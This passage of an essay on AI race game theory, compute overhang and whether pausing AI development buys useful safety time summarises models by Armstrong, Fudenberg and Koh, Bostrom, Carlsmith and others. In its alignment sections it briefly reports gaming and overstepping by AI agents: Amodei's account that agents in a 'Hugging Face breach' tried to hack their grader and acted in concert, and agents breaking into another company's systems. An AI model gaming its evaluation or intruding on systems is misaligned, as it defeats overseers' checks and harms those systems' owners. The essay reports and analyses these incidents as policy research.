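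Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion with a different model, in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If the same total is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed, and the resulting AI is more likely to be disastrous. Above a critical number of firms, the model has everyone racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Below that number, firms still expect a net gain. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it also makes AGI more dangerous depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number.

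A regulatory cap on computing power could therefore reduce risk in one market and raise it in another. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation, limits on resources, ways for firms to make binding commitments, and cautious public entry into the race can each help in some environments. Consolidation also gives more power to whoever is left, a drawback that a model of accident risk doesn't include.

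Competition can also slow firms down. In *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), the advantage of moving first can push firms to deploy too early, especially when their systems are technically similar, but a firm may also wait to learn from its rivals' deployments whether a product is safe. Waiting helps only if the first deployment is survivable and its lessons become known. Unlike the Hugging Face breach, which met both conditions, a disaster of the kind Armstrong and colleagues had in mind would meet neither.

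### Adding luck

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped the assumption that the higher score always wins. In their version a state with a net performance (capability minus safety) of *k*₁ beats one with *k*₂ with probability

exp(*mk*₁) / [exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)].

The number *m* is the decisiveness of the race. If one side is 0.2 ahead, it wins 55% of the time when *m* is 1, 77% when *m* is 6, and practically always when *m* is 50. As *m* grows without limit, the model turns back into the one from 2013. (In that limit they also work out what the laggard does. In the earlier example it picks a safety of 0.2, which leaves it exactly level with the leader on score, so the leader can't relax.)

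Adding a little luck to the model removes the strange result about ties. For two equally capable states that know each other's capabilities, the payoffs imply a safety of 2/(*me*), capped at 1. With an enmity of 0.5, the risk of disaster is 80% when *m* is 20, 33% when *m* is 6 and zero when *m* is 4 or less, because states are less tempted to cut corners when doing so is less likely to work.

Luck also changes how information affects safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues simulated a race with high enmity (0.9) and found that public information was more dangerous than private information only when *m* was above about 6. In less decisive races, where *m* was lower, public information was safer because discouraging competitors who were hopelessly behind reduced the danger more than alerting close rivals increased it. It was still at least as safe for competitors to know nothing as to know their own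 capability.

They illustrate this with Cold War history. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The United States believed it was far behind and rushed to build its own. By 1961, when it learned its mistake, it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four. Accurate information might have prevented that race. Similarly, Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail to build one. Sputnik, by contrast, spurred competition by publicly showing two close rivals how close they were.

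These cases make the mechanism easier to believe, but they are weak evidence for it because they mostly show states spending more and moving faster, while the model is about states taking fewer precautions. Some of the classifications are also generous. South Africa's secret nuclear programme is classed as a small gap with a capable leader, though South Africa was far behind both superpowers.

Several companies sell competing frontier models, and a slight lead doesn't put the others out of business. That suggests the race is not very decisive (a low *m*), which favors openness about capabilities. But Emery-Xu and colleagues expect *m* to be high when a technology is an iteration of an existing one and everybody knows which inputs produce progress, and training a larger model fits that description fairly well. They also think races become more decisive as they go on. In 1940, estimates of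 how much uranium an atomic bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing. By 1942 the Americans could forecast how long the work would take, and secrecy and haste followed. If recursive self-improvement turns small leads into large ones, the AI race could also become more decisive, and an announcement that is harmless today could be dangerous later.

In Emery-Xu and colleagues' basic model, only the winner's system can cause a disaster. When they let the loser's precautions count too, everyone took fewer precautions, because each side bore the whole burden of its own caution but got only part of the benefit. In the case where states know nothing and enmity is 1, precautions that were already incomplete fall by half when the winner's and loser's precautions matter equally. This version looks closer to the present industry, since OpenAI's agents could break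 into another company's systems without OpenAI first winning a race.

### Laggards, and safety work that backfires

A lead that makes the leader careful may also make the laggard desperate. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which two states gradually learn more about a technology. In each period, each state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker one that it understands better.

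When enmity is moderate, or the laggard is too far behind to have much chance, the laggard waits, and the danger rises if it catches up. When enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it gambles on a version it doesn't understand, and the danger falls if it catches up. Stafford and colleagues compare this to runners near the end of a race. Runners who are level may not risk cheating, and those far behind give up, but a runner in between can win only by cutting across the field. When the laggard gambles, the leader may take more risks too, to deploy first.

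This complicates the advice to keep a careful developer ahead. In the 2013 model a bigger lead is never worse, but in this one a moderate lead over a bitter rival can be worse than no lead, because the rival can deploy a dangerous system before the leader finishes its safety work.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people take risks when they fall behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development, and the experimenters varied the maximum risk across three treatments. Participants' choices depended more on the state of the competition than on the level of risk or their own attitudes to risk. This casts some doubt on all the models here, which assume that players weigh risks correctly. However, the risk in the experiment fell on the person who took it, and people playing a game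 are very different from a company with lawyers, a board and outside evaluators.

Stafford and colleagues also found that making a technology safer can make the world more dangerous. Imagine that two states use a cautious version of some system, which has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, and leave a more powerful version alone because its risk is 40%. Researchers then find a way to reduce that 40% to 15%. If this is enough to persuade the states to deploy the powerful version, the risk they actually run has tripled. If the researchers get it down to 3%, everyone is safer than before. (The numbers are invented, but this is the mechanism, which economists call risk compensation.)

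Partial safety progress can increase danger if it persuades developers to deploy a risky system they would otherwise have left unused. Once a system is safe enough, further improvements always help. That point comes sooner when enmity is high, because bitter rivals need less encouragement to deploy the dangerous version and may already be using it. A safety researcher at a frontier company could take this as a reason to ask what a new technique will lead the company to release. It isn't much of a reason to stop the research, since companies already release powerful models whose risks they don't fully understand, and making those models safer doesn't create this problem.

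*The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, models a remedy in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous kind of technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement, because both sides lose something if it breaks down.

### When disaster is worse than losing

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that whether each side prefers to keep racing regardless of what the other does depends on how bad a disaster would be. Many people who think a race is inevitable assume that each side will have this preference. In the paper's model, two states choose either to pause or to race towards superintelligence with a 15% risk of catastrophe. A safe win is worth 1, and a catastrophe is a loss of *C*, which can be greater than 1.

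The model has four kinds of outcome, depending on the size of the lead, the winner's advantage, the uncertainty of the technology and *C*. Both states pause out of self-interest if *C* is high enough, and both race if it is low, especially when the lead is small. In a region between these, both would rather pause together than race together, but each fears being the only one to pause. In another region, the leader pauses but the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

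The older model captures the cost of disaster more fully than Roussel and colleagues suggest. Suppose the winner takes everything, so that winning is worth 1 and losing 0, and a disaster is worth −*C*. If we rescale the payoffs so that winning is still worth 1 but disaster is worth 0, losing is worth *C*/(1 + *C*). This is equivalent to an enmity of 1/(1 + *C*) in Armstrong's formula, so fear of disaster has the same mathematical effect as goodwill towards a rival. If *C* is 4, for example, the enmity is 0.2, and a lead of 0.2 is enough for full precautions.

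What is new is mostly the all-or-nothing choice. Governments can't shave off safety by tiny amounts here, so a close race no longer slides all the way to zero precautions. Roussel and colleagues think this is closer to how governments decide, and they may be right about a moratorium. It is less true of companies, which decide every week how much testing is enough. Two other choices favour their conclusion. A pause removes the risk completely, and the 15% is their own reading of surveys of researchers. (Two of the seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a prohibition on superintelligence.)

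A government also acts on what it believes *C* to be. Roussel and colleagues cite open letters and polls as signs that the perceived cost is rising. But those reflect the views of researchers and the public, and the model is about the people who would have to order the pause.

### Rivals who can watch and respond

In the 2013 model, each team chooses its safety level once and cannot react to the others. Two papers by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh allow reactions, and in them information looks much more helpful.

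In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms develop AI at a fixed speed until they decide to stop for good. Further development raises the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits, while a firm that stops can still earn money from what it has already built. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point where a little more development would raise its profits by a percentage no larger than the added risk of losing them all. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and want to stop too.

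Competition still leads developers to go further than they otherwise would. In one example, the ceiling rises from about 1.0 to about 3.5 units of development time once market share depends on who is ahead.

When one firm in an AI race stops and its rival is slow to notice, the firm that stopped falls behind while the rival keeps raising the risk. If detection is slow enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. But faster detection isn't always better. When each firm is moderately confident that the other is rational, faster detection means a firm loses little by waiting for the other to stop first, and this can destroy an equilibrium in which both would have stopped at once. That equilibrium returns only when detection becomes faster still.

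Real companies can resume work after a pause, and Fudenberg and Koh allow for that in a second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), written after Amodei's call to pace the frontier. Each firm can choose any speed from 0 to 1 and change it at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a constant speed, *g*, between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the level that safety knowledge has reached, and the danger rises the further the firm gets above that level. Pacing, in this model, means advancing exactly as fast as safety knowledge does.

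Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing in a single number, the effective hazard, and compare it with two cutoffs:

- below (1 − *g*)(α − β), firms race, and pacing can't last;
- between that and (1 − *g*)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria;
- above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is still an equilibrium and all-out racing is not.

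With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, two level firms each get a payoff of 0.40 if they pace together and about 0.345 if they race. A firm with a small lead gets only 0.340 if it slows down while its rival keeps racing, so it won't slow down alone. Selfish firms can therefore keep racing even when they would prefer restraint. Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, described roughly this situation in January 2026 when they said they would favour a pause if everyone else paused too.

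In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety progress makes pacing easier. If *g* rises to 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so a much smaller danger is enough to make restraint worthwhile. Safety research in this model raises the speed at which firms can advance without risk, so a firm that holds back gives up less. In Stafford and colleagues' model, it can instead make a reckless option look acceptable. Either could happen, but a technique that reliably shows whether a model is safe seems more likely to have the first effect than one that only makes an unsafe model fail less often. The assumption that safety advances at the same rate whatever the firms do is harder to accept, because frontier companies do much of the safety research themselves and could do more if they slowed down.

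The second paper also looks at internal deployment. Suppose a rival sees a model only when the company releases it, after a lag of *L*. A company that secretly stops pacing can then race for that long before anyone responds, building a lead of *L*(1 − *g*). If the lag is a year and *g* is 0.5, the hidden lead is worth six months of development at full speed. When danger is in the middle range and the hazard doesn't climb too high as firms race ahead, pacing survives only if the lag is below some maximum. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance through evaluators who work inside them.

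Armstrong and colleagues warned against letting rivals see each other's capabilities, and Fudenberg and Koh recommend it. They disagree because their models let a rival do different things with the knowledge. If it can only decide how reckless to be, learning that the race is close makes it more reckless. If it can also match the other side's restraint and speed up again if the other side does, the same knowledge lets both slow down without trusting each other. Companies in 2026 can respond to each other this way at least some of the time, since they release models every few months and can change course between releases. But if one of them expected its next internal model to settle the race, they could only choose how reckless to be.

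However, transparency can't give companies a reason to hold back. If two companies both put the chance of disaster below the lower cutoff, no lag is short enough to sustain pacing, and they will race even when each can see what the other is doing.

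## Would a pause lead to a faster jump afterwards?

In most of the race models, waiting is safe because the danger stops growing while developers hold back. Some critics of a pause think the danger still builds up unseen, as an overhang, and arrives all at once when the pause ends.

Suppose governments ban training runs larger than today's for five years. Chip designers keep improving their products, so the same budget buys more computing power every year. Researchers also find ways to get an equally good model out of less computing. Nobody can put these gains into a bigger model until the ban lifts, and then every developer can do so in the same month. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* explains why gradual progress seems safer: developers can find and fix faults in fairly simple systems before they build much stronger ones. Governments and employers also get time to adjust to one level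 of capability before the next arrives. (Goertzel and Pitt's case for starting early reflected a similar worry.)

The jump wouldn't carry AI past the point it would have reached without a pause. The worry is about how steep the climb is.

### Altman's version

Sam Altman gave the best-known version in February 2023, in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, as a reason to build AGI soon. He wanted a gradual transition, which would give people and institutions time to understand what was happening and put regulation in place. He wrote that many at OpenAI thought the safest combination was "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds", where takeoff means the climb from the first AGI to much more powerful successors. He thought short timelines made a slow takeoff more likely "due to less of a compute overhang". *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* (2024) explains that if the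 first human-level AI needs nearly all the computing power anyone can assemble, nobody can quickly make it much bigger.

That essay appeared just after The Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was seeking up to $7 trillion to make more AI chips. Even 1% of that sum would have nearly doubled the previous year's spending on chip-making equipment. In a later comment on *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety*, its author added that OpenAI had secured up to $1.5 trillion in computing deals in 2025. In *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say this buying showed the overhang argument to be a hollow excuse.

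The purchases show that Altman didn't act on the argument, but it could still be right. The purchases can be partly defended on the grounds that chips in constant use aren't an overhang, and that developers who add them steadily learn something at each step. But Altman's argument depended on computing power being scarce when AGI arrived, and trillion-dollar orders make it less scarce, because chips used to serve customers can quickly be switched to running copies of a new AGI.

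A jump might happen even without a pause. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that an AI that needs much of the world's computing power to run might discover algorithms that let thousands of copies run on the same chips. When a large training run ends, it also frees all the hardware it was using.

### How large is the jump?

PauseAI, a group that campaigns for an indefinite pause, takes the problem seriously. Its *Pausing AI Development Might Go Wrong. How to Mitigate the Risks?* quotes an estimate by the AI researcher Nora Belrose that the computing power a dollar buys in chips doubled about every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, a dollar would buy 4 times as much computing power after a five-year pause and 16 times as much after a ten-year pause.

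Both numbers are tiny beside the growth that the pause would prevent. The computing power used to train frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research group last updated in November 2026. Another five years at that rate would multiply it by 5⁵, or 3,125, and ten years would multiply it by almost 10 million. Most of this comes from spending, since training costs rise 3.5× a year while price-performance rises only 1.49×. (That is faster than the older figure, and gives a factor of 7 over five years instead of 4.)

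So if only chips improve during a five-year pause, developers could resume with training runs 4 to 7 times larger, compared with 3,125 times larger without the pause. But under a ban on large training runs, AI companies could still earn money, build data centres for their customers and improve their algorithms. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) puts algorithmic progress at about 3.5× a year, meaning that each year a developer needs roughly 3.5 times less computing for the same result. Multiplying this by the growth in computing gives the growth in "effective compute", which is 17.5× a year without a pause.

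The table shows how much effective compute could be available at the end of a five-year pause, and how long developers would have taken to gain the same amount at the pre-pause pace.

| What keeps advancing | Possible jump | Time needed at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, at the 2006–2021 rate | 4× | 6 months |
| Chips, at the current rate | 7× | 8 months |
| Chips, with algorithms at half speed | 170× | 1.8 years |
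| Chips and algorithms | 3,900× | 2.9 years |
| Chips, algorithms and spending | 1.6 million× | 5 years |

The complete catch-up in the last row is unlikely. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, and its *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that every tenfold increase in scale adds roughly another year. Companies would have the computing power ready when the pause ended only if they had built it during the pause for some other purpose. Algorithmic progress would probably slow too, because some improvements work only in large models. The blogger felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, gives the example of reasoning models, which would not have worked at the scale of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, however hard researchers had tried.

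The figure of 10 million for ten years without a pause is also too high. If costs kept rising 3.5× a year, the cost of a training run would go from $1 billion to $276 trillion in that time, more than the world economy produces in a year. Growth would have to slow with or without a pause, so a long pause prevents less progress than the simple comparison implies, and the overhang could make up for more of the lost progress.

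### When catching up does harm

Timing matters as well as size. felipecalerof uses "critical window" for the range of capabilities in which preparation helps most, because models are close enough to dangerous ones to be worth studying but aren't yet dangerous themselves.

Suppose capabilities rise by one level a month, the window opens at level 12, and serious danger begins at level 24. Without a pause, the window lasts twelve months. If developers pause for six months at level 6 and then catch up at one and a half levels a month, they reach level 12 in month 16 and level 24 in month 24, the same month as without a pause. The window then lasts only eight months. But if the same pause begins at level 18, with the same catch-up rate afterwards, the window lasts sixteen months.

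The early pause does net harm, but such harm requires developers to recover nearly all the lost ground and to move unusually fast while they are in the window. If they catch up quickly only as far as level 12 and then return to the normal pace, they reach level 24 in month 28. People still have the usual twelve months in the window, and the six-month pause has delayed the danger by four months.

The weaker claim, that a pause helps less than its length suggests, is much easier to believe. It is true if any progress in chips or algorithms during a pause carries over, and some surely would. Many people who cite the overhang go straight from this to concluding that a pause would be worse than nothing, which needs much more argument.

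### Would chips keep improving?

The arithmetic assumes that chips improve at the same rate whether or not anyone may train larger models. Critics of the overhang argument doubt this, because AI is a major source of demand for chips. A pause could lead chipmakers to cut research, investors to put their money elsewhere and students to choose other careers. Companies that make turbines and electrical equipment for data centres are especially cautious. Dwarkesh's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* argues that their new factories pay off only if demand lasts 10 to 30 years. felipecalerof expects chips to advance at full speed through a six-month pause but to slow during a five-year one, because the industry gets better at making chips largely by making a lot of them.

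The reply is that a ban on larger training runs would leave most of the demand for chips in place, because companies would still need them to run the models they already have. Frontier developers probably don't have most of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, though their share may grow a lot within a few years. Invesco's *Are we slowing down AI progress?*, an asset manager's note from September 2026, expected wider adoption to keep demand rising even if frontier development slowed. Supply was already short that spring, when the cost of renting an H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, had risen about 30% since November, as Hindustan Times' *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck* reported. In a shortage, little computing power sits idle, and chipmakers could lose some orders and still sell everything they make.

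Supporters of a pause face a trade-off between its economic cost and the size of the overhang it leaves. A pause only on frontier training would have a relatively low economic cost because AI companies would keep their customers, but the money from those customers would pay for more chips and data centres. A pause broad enough to shrink the chip industry would leave a smaller overhang at a far higher economic cost. PauseAI accepts that cost and wants to pause relevant hardware improvements too. The US–China deal in Plan A would put the supply of new chips under joint control, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*.

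### Has it happened before?

Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, looked for overhangs in the history of other technologies. These are cases where something external, such as a war or a law, stops progress while a key input keeps improving, and progress then jumps back towards its old trend. He looked at several hundred graphs and found one that came close to fitting this description.

Nobody broke the land speed record between 1939 and 1947, and it didn't rise significantly until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. When a record-breaking car first used one, the record rose quickly for two years, though it didn't quite return to its earlier trend. Progress in optical cables and particle accelerators also stalled and then sped up, but for technical reasons specific to each. Heninger couldn't find good data on the cost of alcohol before and after Prohibition,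 but Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become cheap.

He thought overhangs were rare partly because bans are seldom lifted completely. Biologists halted experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974 and resumed them in 1975 under strict guidelines. Some of those guidelines have since loosened, but the rules are still tighter than before the halt.

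One objection to this evidence is that governments have hardly ever stopped work on a strategically important technology and later let it resume, so there were few cases to find. A critic suggested navies as a possible example, because treaties limited battleship building in the 1920s and 1930s and the United States then built an enormous fleet. Heninger checked and found something like an overhang in the American figures. But he considered the data unreliable, and navies grow mainly because countries expect to fight.

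AI may supply a better example. Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and vast amounts of text were in digital form. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) argues that the AI boom has drawn on this untapped potential, and says the world's supply of AI computing power has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022. This shows how quickly AI developers can use up what other industries have built, but it isn't the precedent Heninger was looking for, because the untapped potential didn't come from a pause.

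The land speed record is also more relevant than it looks. Fast cars were a negligible part of the market for jet engines, so the engines improved without them. Heninger thought AI was different because it buys so many of the chips, but most of those chips don't train frontier models. felipecalerof puts final training runs at only about 10% of a developer's research computing, based on one estimate for one company in one year. If that is roughly right, chips could keep improving under a ban on large runs alone, much as jet engines improved without fast cars.

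### Can anyone choose how a pause ends?

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* points out that progress would be faster after a pause only if the pause ended suddenly and developers were able to catch up. Governments could avoid a sudden end by raising the limit on training runs a little each year. If the limit rose 1.49× a year, in step with price-performance, the largest legal run would always cost about the same, so better chips alone would not create room for a jump. There would also be no jump if the limit were never lifted. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would postpone superintelligence until developers can build it safely, potentially for decades.

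The people who design a pause may not control when it ends. A court could strike it down, or a rival's breakthrough could frighten a government into dropping it. A fixed limit also gets harder to enforce over time. If chips and algorithms both kept improving at today's rates, the cost of reaching a given capability would fall about fivefold every year. After five years, a model that had cost $1 billion to train would cost about $260,000, and inspectors would have to watch thousands of organisations instead of a handful.

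Supporters of long agreements recognize this risk. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes unused computing power as "dry tinder" that could lead to a very fast takeoff if an international agreement dissolved. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* points to Plan A's own estimate that its deal would have a roughly 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. Plan A's remedy is "mutually assured compute destruction", in which the United States and China can each destroy the other's AI chips if they are willing to lose their own. That might deter a country from breaking the deal to race ahead, but it requires both governments to leave their most valuable computers open to attack.

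Whether such a deal is worth the risk depends on how dangerous AI would be without it. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* notes that a faster race after a collapse can't make things much worse if extinction is almost certain anyway, but can if the original risk was 10%. Say the deal has a 48% chance of collapsing, and the risk of disaster is 2% if it holds. (The 2% and the figures that follow are invented.) If the risk without a deal is 10% and a collapse raises it to 30%, signing increases the overall risk to about 15%. If the risk without a deal is 75%, signing reduces it to about 49%, even if a collapse makes disaster 99% likely.

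### Which pauses does the argument damage?

The overhang argument is strongest against a short pause that has a fixed end date, covers only large training runs and comes well before models are dangerous. The six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in its 2023 open letter closely fits this description. When the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a debate on pausing AI later that year, the organisers couldn't find anyone to defend a simple pause of that kind, according to Astral Codex Ten, although many of the participants had signed the letter.

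Pacing carries much less risk of a faster jump afterwards, provided that it continues through the critical window. In one version from the AI Futures Project, American companies would have to spend at least 70% of their computing power on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research that they publish, which leaves about 5% for improving capabilities. Progress would continue slowly, and the government could adjust the percentages without ever having to lift the restraint all at once. A complete halt to frontier training under the same scheme would carry more risk, because companies could stockpile training data to use when the halt ended.

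If a developer delays only the release of a model, it accumulates no unused computing power for later. Everyone else still experiences a jump, because they may see no new models for two years and then get two years of progress in a single launch.

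## What is extra time worth?

Even a pause that ends without a jump is useful only if something happens during it that makes the next systems safer. Meanwhile, people keep dying of diseases that better AI might have cured, and the world stays exposed to other dangers it might have reduced. Anyone who wants to slow down therefore needs some idea of how much safer an extra year would make AI.

### Can safety research use the time?

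Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks alignment needs years of work that researchers have to do in sequence. *A note about differential technological development* (2022) gives a toy example in which alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of these in parallel, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 form four pieces that each take 25 years, because every step depends on the one before. If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time to finish. If something brings AGI forward by two years, there is too little time for the sequential work, even if it also gets the other 900 person-years done.

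Soares expects alignment to need new concepts, and thinks fields often find them slowly. A generation of researchers grows up with slightly wrong ideas, learns enough from them to see what is wrong, and finds a better approach. If alignment needs three rounds of that, five years won't be enough, however many people work on it.

Nobody knows how many sequential years of research alignment takes, so a short pause has some chance of giving researchers enough time. If alignment takes 25 years and AGI is five years away, though, a two-year pause would be almost worthless, because researchers would still be 18 years short.

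Fast AI researchers might also shorten those years. An AI that thinks ten times as fast as a person could do 25 years of sequential thinking in two and a half, which adding more people could not achieve. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* considers how far limits on doing research in parallel could slow or prevent an AI-driven explosion in research, but adds that AI systems might develop good research judgement much faster than humans do. The same systems would also speed up capabilities research, so they help only if developers put them to work on safety and can tell whether that work is any good.

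The AI researcher Nora Belrose argued in a 2023 essay that alignment research most needs capable models to study, and that a pause would deprive it of them. Nobody gets a complicated system right the first time, so researchers have to watch what a model does, correct it and watch again. Under a pause they could do this only with models no stronger than GPT-4, which Belrose thought developers could already align pretty well.

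Belrose pointed to the period before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when alignment researchers had no general-purpose system to experiment on. They produced theory, philosophical arguments and a few toy experiments, and Belrose thought little of it had helped and some had misled people. This is decent evidence against pausing before there is anything to study, but much weaker evidence against pausing once researchers have models they don't understand, because they could spend years learning from those models.

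Belrose was also too optimistic about how alignment was going. The essay described training as almost impossible to trick, because the procedure that adjusts the weights acts on the whole network and would almost surely remove a secret plan to do harm. But training favours whatever scores well. Amodei reports that in the Hugging Face breach, the agents tried to hack the grader evaluating them and sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. Similar but less severe incidents have happened at other companies, including Anthropic.

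Amodei agrees with Belrose about slowing down in 2023. Models then couldn't act coherently as agents and weren't capable of much deception or cheating, so he compares slowing down to study their alignment to learning human psychology from bacteria. He thinks current models are different because researchers can learn from them both how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. He believes a slowdown could greatly reduce the risk if it gave developers even one or two extra years before models reach critical capabilities, and they used that time to work on alignment.

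One use for extra time is interpretability research, the effort to work out what happens inside a model. In April 2025 Amodei wrote that AI as a whole was further ahead than this research and advancing very quickly. Slower growth in capabilities would give interpretability a chance to catch up.

The argument about 2026 seems right to me in outline only if "greatly" means something, and Amodei doesn't put a number on it.

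The argument about 2023 is weaker. Amodei counts public deliberation as a good use of time, and governments could have started deliberating with the models available then. Researchers could also have started the conceptual work Soares has in mind. Amodei runs a company that grew enormously by not slowing down in those years, although Belrose made much the same point at the time.

### Why a late month may be worth more

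If safety research depends on having the right systems to study, the value of an extra month depends on when it comes. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, separates the time before AGI is available from the time after. Before, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which lessons will carry over. Afterwards, they can test AGI itself under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. Progress in this second period is quick at first, then slows as they run out of easy problems.

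In one of Bostrom's scenarios, safety work removes 5% of the remaining risk per year before AGI exists. Once AGI exists, the rate jumps to 70% a year for about four months, then drops to 25% for a year, 5% for five years and 2% after that. Starting from a 20% risk, a month of work before AGI lowers the risk by less than 0.1 percentage points, while the first month with AGI lowers it by about 1.9 points. Bostrom chose these rates as illustrations, and nobody has measured the real ones.

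Recursive self-improvement strengthens the case for gaining extra time late in AI development. Suppose researchers notice a dangerous tendency in a model, one that will become catastrophic after twelve more months of progress at the usual speed. If AI makes development four times faster, they have three months to fix it. An extra month then adds a third to their time instead of a twelfth. They may also get more done in that month, since AI can do safety research too.

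A commenter on Soares's post considered the period between when people understand the basic shape of AGI and when it becomes strongly superintelligent, and guessed that each doubling of it could be worth something like 0.5–1% of the future. On that guess, adding a month to a one-year period is worth about ten times as much as adding it to a ten-year period.

However, Bostrom's calculation treats an AGI in the laboratory as harmless until its developer launches it, whereas the Hugging Face breach happened during a test. A developer that stops at the last moment still has a dangerous system, which it needs to contain, protect from theft, and resist using to build the next one.

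The most valuable extra months, those just before AGI is deployed, may also be the hardest to get. Soares doubts there will be much time once AGI is close, because several groups will probably make the same discoveries, security is poor, and excited people will convince themselves it is fine to continue. Bostrom's advice to move quickly towards AGI and slow down just before deploying it works only if someone can slow down at that point.

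### What a slowdown has to allow

This is one reason to prepare for a slowdown in advance. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, calls such preparation "building the brakes" in a 2026 essay on restraining AI development. He argues that anyone who accepts that humanity might survive only with more time, but still opposes any serious restraint, is in effect planning to die in the cases where more time is needed.

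Carlsmith would have developers show that each new level of capability is safe before they move to the next, rather than pause once while researchers solve alignment once and for all. The standards could change if, for example, unapproved projects were catching up. Such a system has to stop dangerous work while allowing safety research on capable models, and someone has to decide when development may continue.

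Within one country, a regulator could do this, just as aviation authorities certify aircraft without building any. It is harder between rival countries, because an inspector checking whether an American model is safe may need to see how it works, and the United States would assume that any Chinese inspector would pass the methods on. If China had a secret project, the methods would help that project, and the pause would have to end sooner.

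Better algorithms limit how long a pause can last, even without leaks. Carlsmith cites an estimate that they halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power could catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. A pause would probably slow algorithmic progress, but AI that does its own research could speed it up. Carlsmith thinks controls on computing power could hold for at least a few years, but doubts they could hold for decades.

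The length of a delay affects what people can use the time for. Yudkowsky and Soares want to use it to enhance human intelligence, so that smarter people can solve alignment. Carlsmith expects this to take more than a decade, because scientists would have to develop the enhancements, produce the enhanced people and then wait for them to do the research. A few years would be much more useful for AI-assisted alignment research, if researchers can trust the AI's help.

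Carlsmith also worries that international restraint could concentrate power or give authoritarian governments an advantage. He thinks these harms could outweigh the benefits even while a significant risk of misalignment remains.

### What waiting costs people alive today

Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. About 170,000 people die every day. If safe superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) could prevent most of those deaths, delaying it by a year would result in around 60 million more deaths.

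For people alive today, there is a simple way to compare this with the risk of disaster. Let *m* be the share of people who die in a year, *p*₀ the risk of catastrophe if developers launch superintelligence now, and *p*₁ the risk if they launch it a year later. Assume that a catastrophe kills everyone and that a successful launch saves everyone still alive. A person's chance of benefiting is 1 − *p*₀ if the launch happens now. If it happens in a year, the person has to survive the year and then the launch, so waiting is better when

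(1 − *m*)(1 − *p*₁) > 1 − *p*₀.

If the current risk is 20%, the right-hand side is 0.8. A death rate of 0.8% means dividing that by 0.992, which gives 0.8065, so *p*₁ has to be below about 19.35%. Waiting a year is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the risk by at least 0.65 percentage points.

The fall in risk needed to justify a year's delay is smaller when the starting risk is higher, because people who die during the wait had less chance of being saved anyway. The required fall is 0.4 percentage points at a starting risk of 50% and 0.8 points at a starting risk of 1%. At 1%, a year of safety work would have to remove four-fifths of the risk, so people who think the danger is that low, and care only about those now alive, have little reason to wait.

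Carlsmith uses a slightly lower death rate, 0.75%, and thinks safety research could easily meet the requirement for at least the first few years. That is a judgement, but the requirement does look low. If Amodei is even roughly right that a year or two could greatly reduce a substantial risk, the benefit of waiting would exceed the requirement many times over.

### How much risk are the benefits worth?

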